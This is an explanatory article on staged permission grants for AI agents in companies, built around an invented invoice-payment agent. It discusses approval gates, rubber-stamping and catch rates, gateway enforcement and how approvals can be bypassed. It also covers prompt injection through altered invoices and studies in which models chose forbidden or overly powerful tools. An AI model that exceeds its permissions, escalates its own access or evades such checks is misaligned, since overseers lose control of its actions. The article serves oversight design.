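# Whether staged permission grants to AI agents inside organizations work as real checkpoints

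## What a staged permission grant is and when it counts as a checkpoint

In a staged permission grant, an organization widens an AI agent's authority in steps. At first the agent may only read data. Later it may make changes that a person approves one by one, and later still it may act alone within some limit. Each defined level of authority is a stage.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a structured request, called a tool call. The request names an operation and its details, such as which command to run, which file to edit, or how much money to send to which account. Ordinary software around the model receives the request and either carries it out or declines it. A permission is the rule that determines which.

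Such rules govern the range of actions open to an agent and its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to proceed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, treats these separately. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and what it may do with each, while autonomy depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. For example, an agent that can only read a supplier database cannot corrupt it, no matter how much autonomy it has.

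An agent's capability is also separate from its permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, compares the agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still has to ask first. The organization picks a level of authority no higher than the agent's capability, and can later raise or lower that level without any change in the agent. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision. Because someone chooses the stage, it is fair to ask how well they choose it.

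In this invented example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices and expands its permissions in four stages. At the first stage, the agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with purchase orders and reports mismatches. At the second, it also drafts payments, which a clerk checks and sends by hand. At the third, the agent calls the bank's payment tool itself, but the clerk must approve each call. At the fourth, it pays invoices under $2,000 without approval and passes larger ones to the clerk. If a fraudster alters the bank details on a genuine invoice, the result at the first stage is a wrong line in a report, while at the fourth stage the agent sends money out of the company.

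### Four gates behind one phrase

People often describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop", but that phrase covers many roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, lists people who set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate an incident afterwards, each with different information and a different amount of time. A manager who approves the plan "pay this week's invoices" can't catch a wrong account number on one of them. A staged grant contains four gates, and any of them can fail while the others work.

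The technical limit determines what the agent can do, even when nobody is watching. At the first stage the invoice agent has no payment tool, and at the fourth the payment software rejects any unapproved sum above the cap. The usual guide for setting such limits is least privilege, the rule that a user or program holds only the access its task requires. IMDA advises companies to enforce it by blocking the tool itself instead of instructing the agent not to use it. But a limit checks only the conditions its designers wrote into it. The $2,000 cap stops a fraudulent payment of $50,000, but unless the company also caps the daily total, 25 fraudulent payments of $1,900 will go through, for a total of $47,500.

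In per-action approval, a person approves or rejects each action the agent proposes before it runs. That person can use knowledge that isn't in any rule, such as the fact that a certain supplier never bills in August. But every request takes some of their attention, even when nothing is wrong with it.

Promotion is the decision to move the agent to a stage with more authority. A single promotion covers thousands of later actions, most of which no one will review before the agent takes them, and whoever makes the decision must rely mainly on the agent's past record.

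In a withdrawal, the company moves the agent back to a stage with less authority (a demotion) or stops it altogether. This usually happens after something has already gone wrong, so it can protect only future payments.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has all four in one system. Policies outside the agent's process restrict which tools it can call. At one of the middle levels, a person approves high-risk actions. To be promoted, the agent must keep its score above a threshold over a window of 50 actions. A fall in its safety score demotes it immediately, and an emergency stop blocks every tool call within seconds. AWS offers this as a pattern to copy and reports no results from companies that run it.

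### Four conditions for a checkpoint

An approval gate that cannot change what runs "records assent and nothing more", Jarmak writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Jarmak describes building an approval queue to hold the decisions an agent was not allowed to make. An audit then found ways around the queue. Some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without a person's approval.

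A checkpoint is a gate where a bad action or a bad promotion is likely to be recognised and can be stopped. This requires four conditions to hold at once.

A permission grant counts as a checkpoint only if approval comes before the action takes effect and the agent cannot bypass it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes a request made after an irreversible step as notification, because there is nothing left to control. For example, a clerk who sees payments on a dashboard five minutes after the bank has sent them cannot stop them. A clerk who approves every payment on one route also lacks control if the agent has a working password for another route.

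The reviewer must also be able to see what distinguishes a good case from a bad one. If the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, even a careful reviewer cannot tell an invoice with an altered account number from a genuine one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. Participants tested the code and looked over its results but did not find the evidence they needed to notice a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Reviewers' visible effort and sense of having checked are therefore not reliable signs that they could see what they needed to judge the case.

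The reviewer must also refuse bad cases at a useful rate, but people who could see a problem do not always look for it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the Singapore ministry MDDI, ties this bias to systems that have performed reliably in the past. Another reason is habituation, in which a person pays less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. For example, a clerk might not check an account number because they assume the agent already has, or because they have seen the same prompt so often that they no longer think about account numbers. In both cases the clerk is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal.

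Finally, a refusal must change what happens. If the agent can split a rejected invoice in two and pay both halves under the cap, the clerk's refusal only delays the fraudulent payment by a few seconds.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) holds that a person oversees effectively only with causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and intentions that fit the role. This framework is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment. The test above uses its first two requirements almost unchanged. Self-control and fitting intentions are harder to use in practice, because a company cannot inspect a clerk's intentions, whereas it can count how many bad payments the clerk refuses. Counting also works for gates with no person in them, such as a spending cap that keeps a record of what it blocked.

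The conditions need slight adjustments for promotion and withdrawal. For promotion, the bad case is an agent that is not ready, and the second condition becomes whether the evidence the manager reviews would look different if the agent were unreliable. For withdrawal, "before the effect" means before the next harmful payment, so speed matters most.

### Three rates and what they show

Three numbers describe how a reviewer behaves:

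- Approval rate = approved requests ÷ all requests
- Catch rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests
- False refusal rate = acceptable requests refused ÷ all acceptable requests

Companies can read the approval rate from their logs. The third condition depends on the catch rate, which the logs do not contain because nobody has marked which requests were harmful.

Suppose the invoice agent asks to make 1,000 payments, 10 of them harmful, and the clerk approves 970. The 30 refusals could include all 10 harmful payments, some of them, or none.

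| | Careful clerk | Careless clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |
| False refusal rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The algebra shows why the approval rate cannot separate them. Write *h* for the share of requests that are harmful, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false refusal rate. Then

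1 − approval rate = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

and with the figures above, 0.03 = 0.01*c* + 0.99*f*. That is one equation with two unknowns. The catch rate can lie anywhere between zero and 100%, and the false refusal rate only has to shift by a single percentage point to make up the difference. A clerk who picked 30 requests to refuse by drawing lots would also show a 97% approval rate, and would miss all ten harmful payments about three times in four.

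When a clerk refuses fewer requests than there are harmful ones, the approval rate does limit what share of the harmful requests the clerk can have caught. A clerk who approves 998 of the 1,000 requests can have caught at most two of the ten harmful ones, or 20%. To calculate this limit, a company needs some idea of how many harmful requests there were.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and says a rate that high suggests many of them click through reflexively. IMDA says more cautiously that a low rate of human overrides "may signal" rubber-stamping. Anthropic also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful users would approve nearly all of those too, so the 97% rate is consistent with either careful or reflexive approval. Anthropic's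 better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which reviewers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

Planting cases with a known right answer is the most direct way to measure a catch rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes such tests in the evidence it asks for when a firm says that people approve an agent's actions, with the planted action blocked before it can do harm. It also asks for the time reviewers take, how often they edit or reject, and what the screen shows them. Those are useful clues, but a reviewer can take a long time and still miss errors. According to the document, where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. If the clerk approves everything, the invoice agent at the third stage in effect pays alone and without any cap, which is more authority than the company's policy gives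 it even at the fourth stage. The cap at the fourth stage would not help either, since the larger invoices go to the same clerk.

The catch rate a gate needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a harmful payment costs the company $2,000, a wrongly refused one costs $20 in delay, and each review takes $2 of the clerk's time. The careful clerk then prevents $20,000 of losses at a cost of $2,400, while the careless clerk costs $2,600 and prevents nothing. At the careful clerk's rate of false refusals, catching two of the ten harmful payments would cover the cost, even though the other eight would go through. That gate would be worth having, but the company would be wrong to tell its auditors that a person has verified every payment.

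### The case for stages and the case against

Supporters start from the damage an untested agent can do. AWS observes that most teams choose between full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access, which wastes most of what the agent could do. Staged grants offer something in between. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so people have to judge its behaviour while it runs. A period of narrow authority lets them do that while mistakes can do less damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the hope that companies will relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption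 of agentic AI services* (2026), written with government security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access and when to roll it back.

Sceptics expect the steps to become a formality. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines two guards for the same coding agent. One interrupts its human reviewer five times, and the reviewer reads each request. The other asks for hundreds of approvals, and by the three-hundredth the tired reviewer approves a malicious action, so more oversight produces a worse result. In the paper's demonstration, safety was highest when the system referred some, but not all, of its actions to a person. Jarmak cites a 2022 study by Ben Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers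 and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them. On this view, a useless gate also does harm, because managers relax once someone has signed, and when a payment goes astray the blame falls on the clerk, who had the least practical control over it.

Permissions can also remain in place after the judgment that justified them no longer holds. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and evaluates the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every entry.

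Supporters and sceptics agree that technical limits work on what they cover, since an agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone. They disagree about what human approval shows. Supporters treat each payment the clerk approves as a small piece of evidence that the agent can handle more, while sceptics say it is evidence only if the clerk would have refused a bad one. With the careless clerk at the third stage, ten fraudulent payments enter the agent's record as approved, and the manager deciding on promotion sees the same 97% that the careful clerk would have produced. The promotion then removes the clerk from every payment under $2,000. Evidence from outside the approval process, such as a supplier's complaint that its money never arrived, could help the manager distinguish the two records, provided that somebody adds it to the agent's file before the decision.

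## How permission stages are defined and enforced

What the invoice agent gains from a promotion depends on how the company defined its stages. Published schemes use different criteria, so the same agent can look tightly restricted under one and almost unrestricted under another.

AWS divides its stages, which it calls tiers, by kind of operation. A performance score places each agent in one of four. The last column applies them to the invoice agent:

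| Tier | What the agent may do | What a person does | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Read and list | Everything else | Looks up invoices and purchase orders |
| Supervised | Also write | Approves high-risk actions | Requests payments, which the clerk approves |
| Trusted | Execute and modify | Reviews flagged anomalies | Pays suppliers, and the clerk looks at unusual payments |
| Autonomous | Everything | Audits afterwards | Pays every invoice, and the clerk reads the log |

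Only the supervised tier clearly requires a person's approval before an action. AWS does not specify whether a flagged action at the trusted tier waits for the reviewer, and if it does not, that tier has no human checkpoint.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, divides stages by the person's role instead. In its example, the same agent uses the same tools at every stage to write a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator edits a shared plan and splits the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives direction when the agent asks for it, but the agent writes and carries out the plan. An approver only supplies logins and signs off on kinds of action chosen in advance. An observer can only read the activity log and press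 an off switch.

These two scales can move in opposite directions. At the company's first stage, the invoice agent reads every incoming invoice and involves a person only when it reports a mismatch. At the third stage, it cannot pay anyone without the clerk. The third stage is therefore higher if the company measures what the agent can do, but lower if it measures autonomy, which the essay defines as how far the agent works without a person. A company that tracks only an "autonomy level" could give the agent a payment tool and record the change as a tightening.

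The essay does not tell a company which level to choose. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil start with that decision, using one five-step scale for capability and another for permission. A system's capability sets the highest permission level it can receive. Reviewers start at that level and step down until the risk is acceptable. If the system is too risky even at the lowest level, it goes back for redesign.

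ExxonMobil keeps two working AI systems one level below the highest level of autonomy each could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run whole workflows alone, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can check its answers against a known truth, and engineers cannot correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The company based both limits largely on whether someone could verify the output and reverse the action. Zheng and colleagues have yet to study how much reviewers differ in the levels they assign.

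The same level number means different things on these scales, so a buyer told only that an agent is "level 4" doesn't know who can stop a payment. A level 4 agent has full access under AWS's scheme, but under the Knight Institute's it still needs a person to sign off on consequential actions. ExxonMobil's fourth level lets an agent pursue a goal within fixed constraints without anyone approving the steps. At the fourth level in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), people watch for anomalies and step in when they see one. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote the proposal because companies lack a shared vocabulary.

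### What happens when the agent makes a call

AWS enforces its tiers with a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools. Suppose the invoice agent is on probation and tries to pay a $900 invoice.

The agent first requests a list of tools from the gateway, which returns only those that some rule could permit at the agent's tier. An agent on probation gets two tools, neither of which is the payment tool. AWS reasons that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen.

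The agent might still try to call a withheld tool, for instance because the tool's name appears in an old log. Quick filters inside the agent's process then check the call for known hijacking phrases, passwords in the details and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. AWS treats these filters as a first pass. The decisive check happens outside the agent's process, where a fault in the agent's code cannot switch it off.

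The gateway compares the call with rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions. According to AWS's documentation, the gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. During probation, one rule forbids writing, executing and deleting, so the $900 payment fails even if another rule already permits payments under $2,000.

Promotion removes the forbid, and demotion puts it back. Demotion is quick and thorough because nobody has to find and remove permissions one by one. But permits can accumulate unnoticed while the forbid is in place. Whoever removes it puts all of them into effect at once, including any that a colleague wrote for a test and forgot.

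The rules can depend on who is asking and on the details of the request. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The code requires the amount to be less than 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That error is harmless, but it shows that a rule can differ from the policy it is meant to enforce. The difference may be larger when software writes the rule. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can describe a rule in ordinary language and have it automatically converted to Cedar. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a different system, AgentSpec, whose automatically generated rules covered only about 71% of the constraints needed. Before relying on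 a payment cap, a company should test one payment just under it and one just over.

The gateway also has a log-only mode, useful for testing, that evaluates the rules and records the results but blocks nothing. If a company forgets to switch it off, the gateway will log forbidden payments without stopping them. In enforcing mode, AWS specifies that the rules apply to tool traffic that passes through the gateway, so an agent that can get the bank password some other way can still bypass the rules.

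Agents can also hand work to other agents. AWS applies the lowest tier found anywhere in the chain, so the invoice agent on probation can't pay a supplier by asking a trusted payment agent to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, goes further by having an agent pass on only the part of its authority that the subtask needs. If one trusted agent asks another to read a scanned invoice, the lowest-tier rule leaves the helper with the power to pay, which this design would prevent.

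### Least privilege, identities and credentials

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. The principle is harder to apply to an AI agent than to an ordinary program because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that this flexibility makes it tempting for developers to give an agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

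The paper applies the rule at five points, each of which has a counterpart in the invoice agent's work:

- **Visible tools.** The agent sees only the tools its stage requires.
- **Each call.** It uses the payment tool only at a step that calls for a payment.
- **Details of the call.** The payment tool accepts only accounts on file and sums under the cap.
- **Returned data.** A supplier lookup returns the order number and amount, without the supplier's tax records.
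- **Delegation.** A helper that reads scanned invoices does not inherit the power to pay.

A scheme with stages called "read" and "write" only partly settles the first two. The altered bank account from the first section falls under the third, because paying the wrong account uses the same tool as paying the right one.

Companies usually grant access by role. An accounts clerk's role might include entering invoices, editing supplier records and running reports. An agent that logs in as the clerk can do all three, although it may need to do only one. The log then records the agent's actions under the clerk's name, and the company can't cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. An agent can instead have its own account. AWS's documentation has examples of both arrangements, with one refund rule tied to a user named John and another to a separate user called "refund-agent".

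Giving the agent a separate identity solves those problems but can hide whose request it is serving. ExxonMobil's data-repair system therefore passes the user's identity with the request to a coordinating agent and then to the tool. If the invoice agent did the same, a payment record would name both the agent and the clerk who started the run.

An agent with a verified identity can still make a request that nobody with authority intended. For example, an invoice can contain text that the model mistakes for instructions, which is called prompt injection. The agent might then use its own valid credentials to send money to the attacker. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because someone without authority tricks a program that has it. To limit the damage, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that high-stakes credentials last only as long as the task. Routine, reversible work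 can keep standing permissions.

Under that arrangement, the invoice agent would receive a credential for the Friday payment run that expires when the run ends. An attacker who hijacked the agent on Saturday could not use the expired credential. But an altered invoice in Friday's batch would arrive while the credential was still valid, so the short lifetime would not stop that payment.

### Telling an agent not to, and making it unable to

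A company can also try to define a stage in the agent's instructions, for example by writing "do not make payments" in its prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well this works on 200 tasks designed to get a model to use a tool outside its role. In one, a user claims to be the chief financial officer and orders an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. Each model was shown between 71 and 182 tools.

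| Model | No guidance | Prompt listing the allowed tools | Other tools hidden and every call checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The zeros follow from the design, since no model can select a tool that is missing from its list, so the new information is in the middle column. Those rates are probably higher than a current agent's would be, because all three models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026 and Uppala forced them to pick a tool, so they could not refuse. A stronger model that is free to refuse might do much better, but a company would still have to measure the rate again with every new model, whereas the enforced limit stays the same.

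Even when permissions are enforced, an agent can misuse the tools it is allowed to use. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that none of their permitted tools could satisfy, this time letting them decline. With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama still called a tool for 71 of them. An invoice agent without a payment tool, for example, may respond to "pay this" by editing the supplier's record.

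Written instructions are nonetheless common. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 14 let users write policies for the agent. Coding agents often read these policies from a plain text file, and compliance depends on the model. Sixteen products had settings that limit the agent, such as which folders it may open, and 15 asked for approval while the agent worked.

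An agent may also use more power than it needs without breaking any rule. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three modest tools and three powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. This was more common after a tool failed. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had. The failures were temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, and were unrelated to permissions.

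Labels can reduce this behaviour. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks with a note on each tool's power added to its description. For one model, Qwen3.5-397B, premature use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% of tasks to 19.1%. It fell to 2.9% when the prompt also told the model to use the least power necessary. But the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks, often after trying each modest tool once, even though a second try would have worked. In the invoice case, the agent might switch to a bulk-upload tool that checks less if the bank's payment service times out. The company can prevent that by leaving the bulk tool out of the stage.

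### Why read, write and execute are poor measures of risk

AWS's lowest tier allows reading, which can leak secrets even though it leaves records unchanged and is usually assumed to be safe. For example, the invoice agent may read a mailbox in which someone once sent a colleague the bank password, which puts the password in the model's context. If the agent can also search the web, it can send the password outside the company in a search query, even though both tools count as read-only.

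The write class is too broad in a different way, since it covers both adding a comment to an invoice and sending $50,000 abroad. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of two tools that change an employee's manager. One records the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while the other overwrites the database directly and skips them. People do not classify such tools consistently. The study sorted tools into read, write and administer under written guidelines, and an independent rater then classified 150 of them. The rater disagreed on 27, including 20 that the study had labelled write and the rater considered administrative. A stage that allows writing but not administration can therefore permit different tools depending on who classifies them.

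Execution is the least informative class, because a script can do whatever its author put in it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in coding agents. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. They then inspected the code and ran tests to determine which outcomes the agent could bring about in each operating mode of three products, and who else had to take part.

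OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode, but only Gemini CLI's limits the outcomes an agent can produce. In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it can still run commands, which can edit files. Plan and the ordinary Build mode therefore allowed the same 537 outcomes, and the agent could produce all of them alone in either mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the ability to run commands, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

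In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the agent could bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes in Ask mode, and 279 of these required the user's approval. Full Access mode raised the total by only two and removed the need for approval, so almost all the protection Ask adds depends on the user refusing requests. Chen and colleagues count any required reviewer as a second participant, however carelessly that person reviews. They also count which outcomes are possible, not how likely or harmful they are, so their numbers show where a checkpoint could be but don't measure how well it works.

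Harm can also come from a combination of individually permitted actions. Suppose a purchasing agent may update suppliers' contact and bank details, and the invoice agent may pay approved suppliers up to $2,000. If a fraudster persuades the purchasing agent to change a supplier's account number, the invoice agent could pay a genuine bill to the fraudster's account without either agent exceeding the permissions of its stage.

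*Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that depend on what an agent did earlier. Such a rule could block a payment after the same agent has read something from an untrusted source. But the rule is based on one agent's history, so it would probably miss a change made by another department's agent the day before. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that a company examine what agents in different departments could achieve together when it designs its permissions.

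It would help to define the stages by outcome. For the invoice agent, the outcomes that matter most are money leaving the company, a supplier's bank details changing and confidential data going outside. Edits that someone can restore from a backup matter less. The company can then check every tool and every other agent to see which could produce each outcome. This takes longer than sorting tools into read and write, and the company has to update the list whenever someone adds a tool. But it would flag the purchasing agent, which would look harmless in a review of the payment system alone.

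### What an approval prompt asks for

Stages that include human approval differ in how much a single yes covers. The main kinds of prompt look like this for the invoice agent:

| Prompt | What the clerk agrees to | What the clerk can check |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Pay $1,840 to this supplier at this account | Every detail of the payment |
| A plan | Pay the 60 invoices on this list | The list, if it shows amounts and accounts |
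| A session | Allow payments until the program closes | Nothing about payments the agent has yet to propose |
| A change of scope | Allow payments to new suppliers from now on | The reason for the change and the agent's record |

Reavis places approval of single actions at one level and approval of plans at the next, which requires controls that keep the agent within the approved plan. Controls can do this only if the plan is exact enough to check actions against. If the clerk approves a list of 60 invoices, the gateway can compare each payment with the list and block any that isn't on it. If the clerk approves the sentence "settle this week's invoices", the gateway has nothing exact to compare payments with, and the agent decides what the sentence covers. Approving a list also interrupts the clerk once instead of 60 times, but the clerk still has to check 60 account numbers.

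A clerk who approves a session prompt raises the agent's authority for that session without checking the record that a manager would consult before promoting the agent. Some products also offer an "always allow" button, which stores the permission for later sessions.

A permission stage also needs a way to determine when a prompt appears. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not recognise which ones are consequential. If the invoice agent treats a changed account number as a routine correction, the clerk never gets a prompt. A gateway rule that stops every payment to a new account does not depend on the agent's judgment.

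Expanding an agent's scope needs a different approver and a different prompt from those used for individual actions. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorize an agent that needs approval for each action, while a formal review board might have to authorize one that acts alone within set boundaries. By that standard, the clerk who approves individual payments should not also decide whether the agent may pay new suppliers. If that question appears in the same window as the day's payments, with the same button, the clerk can expand the agent's permissions without noticing.

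## How much authority companies grant, and how it widens without a decision

Many companies now let AI systems do things that needed a person's approval a year ago. Survey estimates of how many vary, and few surveys cover whether anyone decided on the change. An agent can gain access without approval from the manager who decides whether to expand its authority, through a saved setting, a borrowed login or permissions left over from a pilot project.

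### What companies say they grant

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026). Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Illumio published the survey, which covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 2026). The company sells tools that limit which systems can connect to each other, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that agents have too much access.

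A company also counts towards the 70% figure whether it has handed over one trivial decision or fifty important ones. The company with the invoice agent would count from the day the agent paid its first $40 bill unaided.

Three other surveys asked related questions. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran one (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). The research firm Vanson Bourne ran another (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Harvard Business Review Analytic Services ran an earlier one, sponsored by AWS and the software company Workato (Fortune, 2025).

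| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | 43% trust agents only with limited or routine tasks |
| Stack Overflow, June 2026 | 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries | 63% rarely or never let agents finish tasks without a person |
| Illumio, October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 70% let AI take actions that needed approval a year before |
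| Vanson Bourne, November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act without routine review |

The answers conflict less than they seem to, because the same company can belong in both the 63% and the 70%. Its agent might restart a stuck server by itself while its developers approve every code change. The Vanson Bourne figures also cover older kinds of automation, such as software that repeats fixed steps, and they reflect what managers believe their teams are running. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers willingness instead, and reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval, even though most want IT operations that run themselves.

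VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asks more narrowly whether companies let an agent's changes go into production, meaning the live systems a business runs on, after automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August 2026. The August figure combines the 32% that already allowed it with the 24% that were still building towards it.

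The July and August samples are only loosely comparable. Each was a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and August's had 140 people, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. A larger share of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, 53% against 44% in July. That can't explain the fall. Among those buyers, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes dropped from 88% in July to 61% in August, and because they were the more permissive group in July, having more of them in the sample should have pushed the August figure up slightly.

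The two groups may still have differed in other ways, such as industry or company size. Plumb notes a statistically significant rise, from 20% to 42%, in the share expecting to keep human approval, but a significance test assumes random sampling, and these respondents selected themselves. In VentureBeat's June survey, about two-thirds allowed or planned to allow unreviewed changes, according to a summary republished by Machine Learning Times. That share was roughly 67%, 75% and 56% in three successive months, and it is hard to tell whether companies changed their minds or VentureBeat heard from different companies.

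None of these numbers measures how much damage an agent could do. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, comes closer by listing the systems that agents can write to. It puts agents' write access at 53% for collaboration tools, 40% for email, 25% for code repositories and 8% for identity providers, the systems that create accounts and assign access. The last figure is probably the most worrying, since an agent that can edit the identity provider may be able to expand its own access. In Illumio's survey, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision.

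### Companies that describe their stages

Organizations appear more cautious in interviews than in the surveys. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarises an OECD study of practitioners at 25 organizations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents where the task was clearly structured, someone could check the result, and mistakes were reversible or had limited consequences. Many let an agent work alone up to a fixed point, where it had to wait for a person.

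The organizations call these points checkpoints, but interviews can't establish whether the person at each one would recognise a bad case. Neither can *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic survey in which 74% of respondents relied on people to validate their agents' output. In one of its case studies, an agent recommends repairs to a system and engineers carry them out, much as the clerk sends the payments that the invoice agent drafts at its second stage.

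*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes the stages of authority given to AI agents at a large cloud provider. Malik works in network operations at Microsoft, where agents diagnose and repair faults in equipment such as routers. At level 0, an agent suggests a repair and an engineer performs it. At level 1, the agent performs the repair after approval. At level 2, it acts without waiting for approval and people review the result afterwards. At level 3, it handles approved categories of fault with nobody involved. At level 4, it can also refine its own procedures.

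To be promoted, an agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: success rate, time to repair, unnecessary actions, reversals, and how often people override it. If failures in one category of fault exceed a limit, the system automatically demotes the agent for that category only. The invoice company could similarly let its agent pay utility bills without approval while still requiring approval for payments to building contractors. Promotion is automatic, but it still involves a decision, because somebody chose the thresholds in advance.

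Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults by itself, acts unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and has never affected customers with an unnecessary action. But the paper gives no counts of faults, promotions or demotions, so readers can't tell whether the promotion gate has ever blocked a promotion. Reviewers who approve the agent's actions without checking them could also skew the override measure.

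OpenAI applies stages to whole models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. People then review very little of what the agents do inside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's reporting that between one and ten in every 100,000 internal coding runs go to a reviewer. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, at most roughly one in a million of all transcripts. Such sparse human review of single actions can't make up for a poor decision to promote a model, so the companies depend heavily on the promotion review and their automated monitors.

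### How access grows between promotions

Permission creep is the gradual buildup of access that nobody removes. It is an old problem with employees. Someone who moves from purchasing to accounts, for example, may keep the purchasing login for years. Agents can accumulate access much faster, because the software prompts users to add permissions during a task.

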